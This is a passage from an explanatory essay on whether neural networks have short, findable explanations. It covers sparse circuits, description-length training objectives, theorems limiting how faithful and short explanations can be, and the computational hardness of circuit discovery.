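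A researcher took about a day to understand a circuit, and the team chose the three it studied because they looked simple. Sparser models of the same total size were easier to interpret but less capable. Enlarging a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both interpretability and capability. The larger size hardly lengthens the description, since identifying a nonzero weight takes 30 bits in a model with a billion weights and 20 bits in one with a million. But the team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Yan and colleagues cite a figure of 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as for an ordinary model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues doubt that such models will ever match the leading ones.

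They also call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, but *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides some evidence that a substantial share of these models' nonzero weights can be interpreted individually.

The rule that sets small weights to zero adds very little training code but makes the circuits far smaller. As with MD4 and MD5, the details of the specification seem to matter much more than its length.

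### Whether shorter descriptions are easier to understand

These methods count features, pieces or connections in the hope that a description with fewer of them will be easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues make that hope explicit by separating two quantities. The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe the network's parts and how they fit together. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to explain to a person what those parts mean. If a new way of dividing the network saves 500 bits of representation but adds 700 bits of interpretation, the network's description is shorter but the full explanation is 200 bits longer.

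Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always improves the explanation if the code gives shorter descriptions to the divisions that people find easier to interpret. That condition assumes much of what one would like to prove. It is also hard to check, because the interpretation cost depends on the reader's knowledge and goals. They suggest that the condition may often hold approximately, because a network that performs a task well probably uses regularities that people also recognise. Their proofs don't depend on this conjecture. The sparse circuits support the conjecture for simple tasks, but they don't show that people would recognise the regularities behind harder tasks.

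### Whether training finds the short solutions

MDL can also serve as a training objective. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) add the number of bits needed to describe a transformer's weights to the number needed to correct its errors. They prove that, as the transformers grow, the smallest possible total comes within a constant of the smallest total any two-part code could achieve. The proof doesn't show that training will find a transformer that reaches this total.

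To test that, they had transformers decide whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. They trained some transformers from random weights and started another with weights set by hand to solve the task. All of them were right on every training example.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe the final weights | Accuracy on unfamiliar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Errors only | not reported | 56.4% |
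| Random | Errors and description length | 2.8 million | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Errors and description length | 870 | 100% |

The hand-set weights score much better on the objective, but gradient descent from a random start didn't find anything like them. Shaw and colleagues examined a similar failure in a smaller network. Their code needs few bits when the weights cluster tightly around a few values, but during training the clusters merged into a single broad cluster. They suspect that this merging contributes to the failure and that a better training method could avoid it.

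The result covers one task, but it shows that a network can perform a simple task on its training data without containing the short solution. The 2.8 million bits are also only the weights' length under one encoding, and the training code with its random seeds may be a much shorter description of the same weights.

### Theorems about the length of explanations

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model, and measures the complexity of both by Kolmogorov complexity. If the explanation's complexity is lower than the model's by more than a constant, the two must disagree on at least one input, because if they agreed on every input, the program for the explanation would also be a program for the model, and the model couldn't be more complex.

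A single disagreement may not matter. The explanation that Jane Street's network computes ordinary MD5 hashes is wrong for long inputs, but it was good enough to solve the puzzle. Rao also proves that an explanation that only has to work near one input can on average be at least as accurate as a general explanation of the same length, because the general explanation is one of the candidates. The theorem compares the explanation with the shortest program for the model, not with a list of the model's weights. AlphaZero has a short program, so the theorem doesn't rule out a short and perfect explanation of it, although using that explanation might take an enormous amount of computation.

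Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a more ambitious result. They conclude that the following conditions can't all hold together:

- the task is complex;
- the AI performs it well;
- the explanation is completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every output as precisely as anyone likes;
- the explanation is short enough for a person to interpret.

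Leaving out a constant and some small logarithmic terms, their inequality is

E[−log₂ Q(*y*|*x*)] + E[*ℓ*] ≥ E[C(*y*|*x*)]

E stands for an average over the inputs *x* and correct outputs *y*. Q(*y*|*x*) is the probability the AI gives the correct output, and *ℓ* is the length of the explanation in bits. C(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *y* when given *x*. The proof uses a two-part code. Anyone with the explanation can calculate Q and use it to encode *y* in about −log₂ Q(*y*|*x*) bits. The explanation and this code together describe *y*, so they can't be shorter than its shortest description. For example, if correct outputs have an average complexity of 10,000 bits and the AI's predictions let someone encode them in an average of 4,000 bits, the explanation needs at least about 6,000 bits.

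The inequality never requires an explanation much longer than a typical output. A program can always print *y* by containing a copy of it, so C(*y*|*x*) is at most about the length of *y*. For a chatbot that writes a page at a time, the inequality can't rule out a perfect explanation one page long. It could require a longer explanation for an image generator, whose outputs can take up megabytes.

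Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations are always incomplete. Their inequality doesn't establish this for models with short outputs, though it may still be good advice. They treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for interpretation. They leave open what limits apply when explanations are only approximately faithful or when computing time is limited. They endorse explaining only the important parts of a model's behaviour, or using a simpler model that performs less well but can be explained completely.

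### The cost of finding a small circuit

Even if a short explanation exists, someone still has to find it. Chaitin's incompleteness theorem limits what anyone can prove about whether a description is the shortest. Other theorems concern how much computation it takes to find small networks and circuits, problems that an exhaustive search would eventually solve.

Many of these problems are NP-hard. An efficient method for solving any NP-hard problem would also provide one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most researchers believe no such method exists. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest number of neurons such a network needs for a given job is NP-hard, even if the network has only one input. Finding the best pair of sparse matrices is also NP-hard, so Yan and colleagues use an approximate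 method.

The problem can remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) concerns the smallest set of neurons that can produce a behaviour with all the others switched off. Finding this set is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. This is still true if the set can be larger than the minimum by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the circuit's size.

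Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, studied how hard it is to find the smallest set of inputs that settles a network's decision with a given probability. They proved that no efficient method can guarantee a set much closer to the minimum size than the full set of inputs, unless P = NP (that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve).

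In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable in multi-layer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, and that some remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough. They also identified more modest questions about circuits that efficient methods can answer.

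All these results describe the worst case. Like the theorems about one-way functions, they don't show that trained networks are among the hard cases. Gao and colleagues found small circuits by gradient descent, with no guarantee that they were the smallest. Many purposes don't require that guarantee. A 150-piece explanation of the princess sentence could be useful even if 140 pieces would have been enough.
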